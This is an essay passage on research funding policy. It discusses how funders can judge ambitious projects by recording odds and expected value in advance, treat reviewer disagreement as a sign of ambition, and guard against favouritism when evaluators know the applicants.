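People may also excuse any failure by calling the project ambitious. Recording the odds in advance only partly prevents this, since a bad idea also has a low chance of success. The funder should also record what success would be worth. A $300,000 project with a 10% chance of producing something worth $1 million has an expected value of only $100,000, so it's a poor bet even if it's ambitious.

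Disagreement between reviewers is another sign of ambition that a funder can see before the result is known. In a separate study of ARPA-E, Goldstein and Kearney found that its programme directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce projects' short-term performance. However, reviewers can also disagree because a proposal is badly written.

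The objection that small communities judge people by friendship is harder to answer. Evaluators who already know most of the applicants may see a well-liked researcher's failure as a brave attempt and a stranger's as incompetence. Leniency that depends on personal judgement could make this worse by giving evaluators another way to favour people they like. References carry the greatest risk, because people naturally write warmer ones for their friends.

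Defenders of these practices can reply that friendship already influences who gets a grant, and that written odds and reviews would at least make favouritism easier to spot. Their reply is strongest for benefits that follow a fixed rule, such as three months' pay for every grantee when a project ends, because a stranger receives the same amount as a friend. Friendship can still affect who gets the grant, so the funder would also need some evaluators from outside the community, even though they will understand the research less well.
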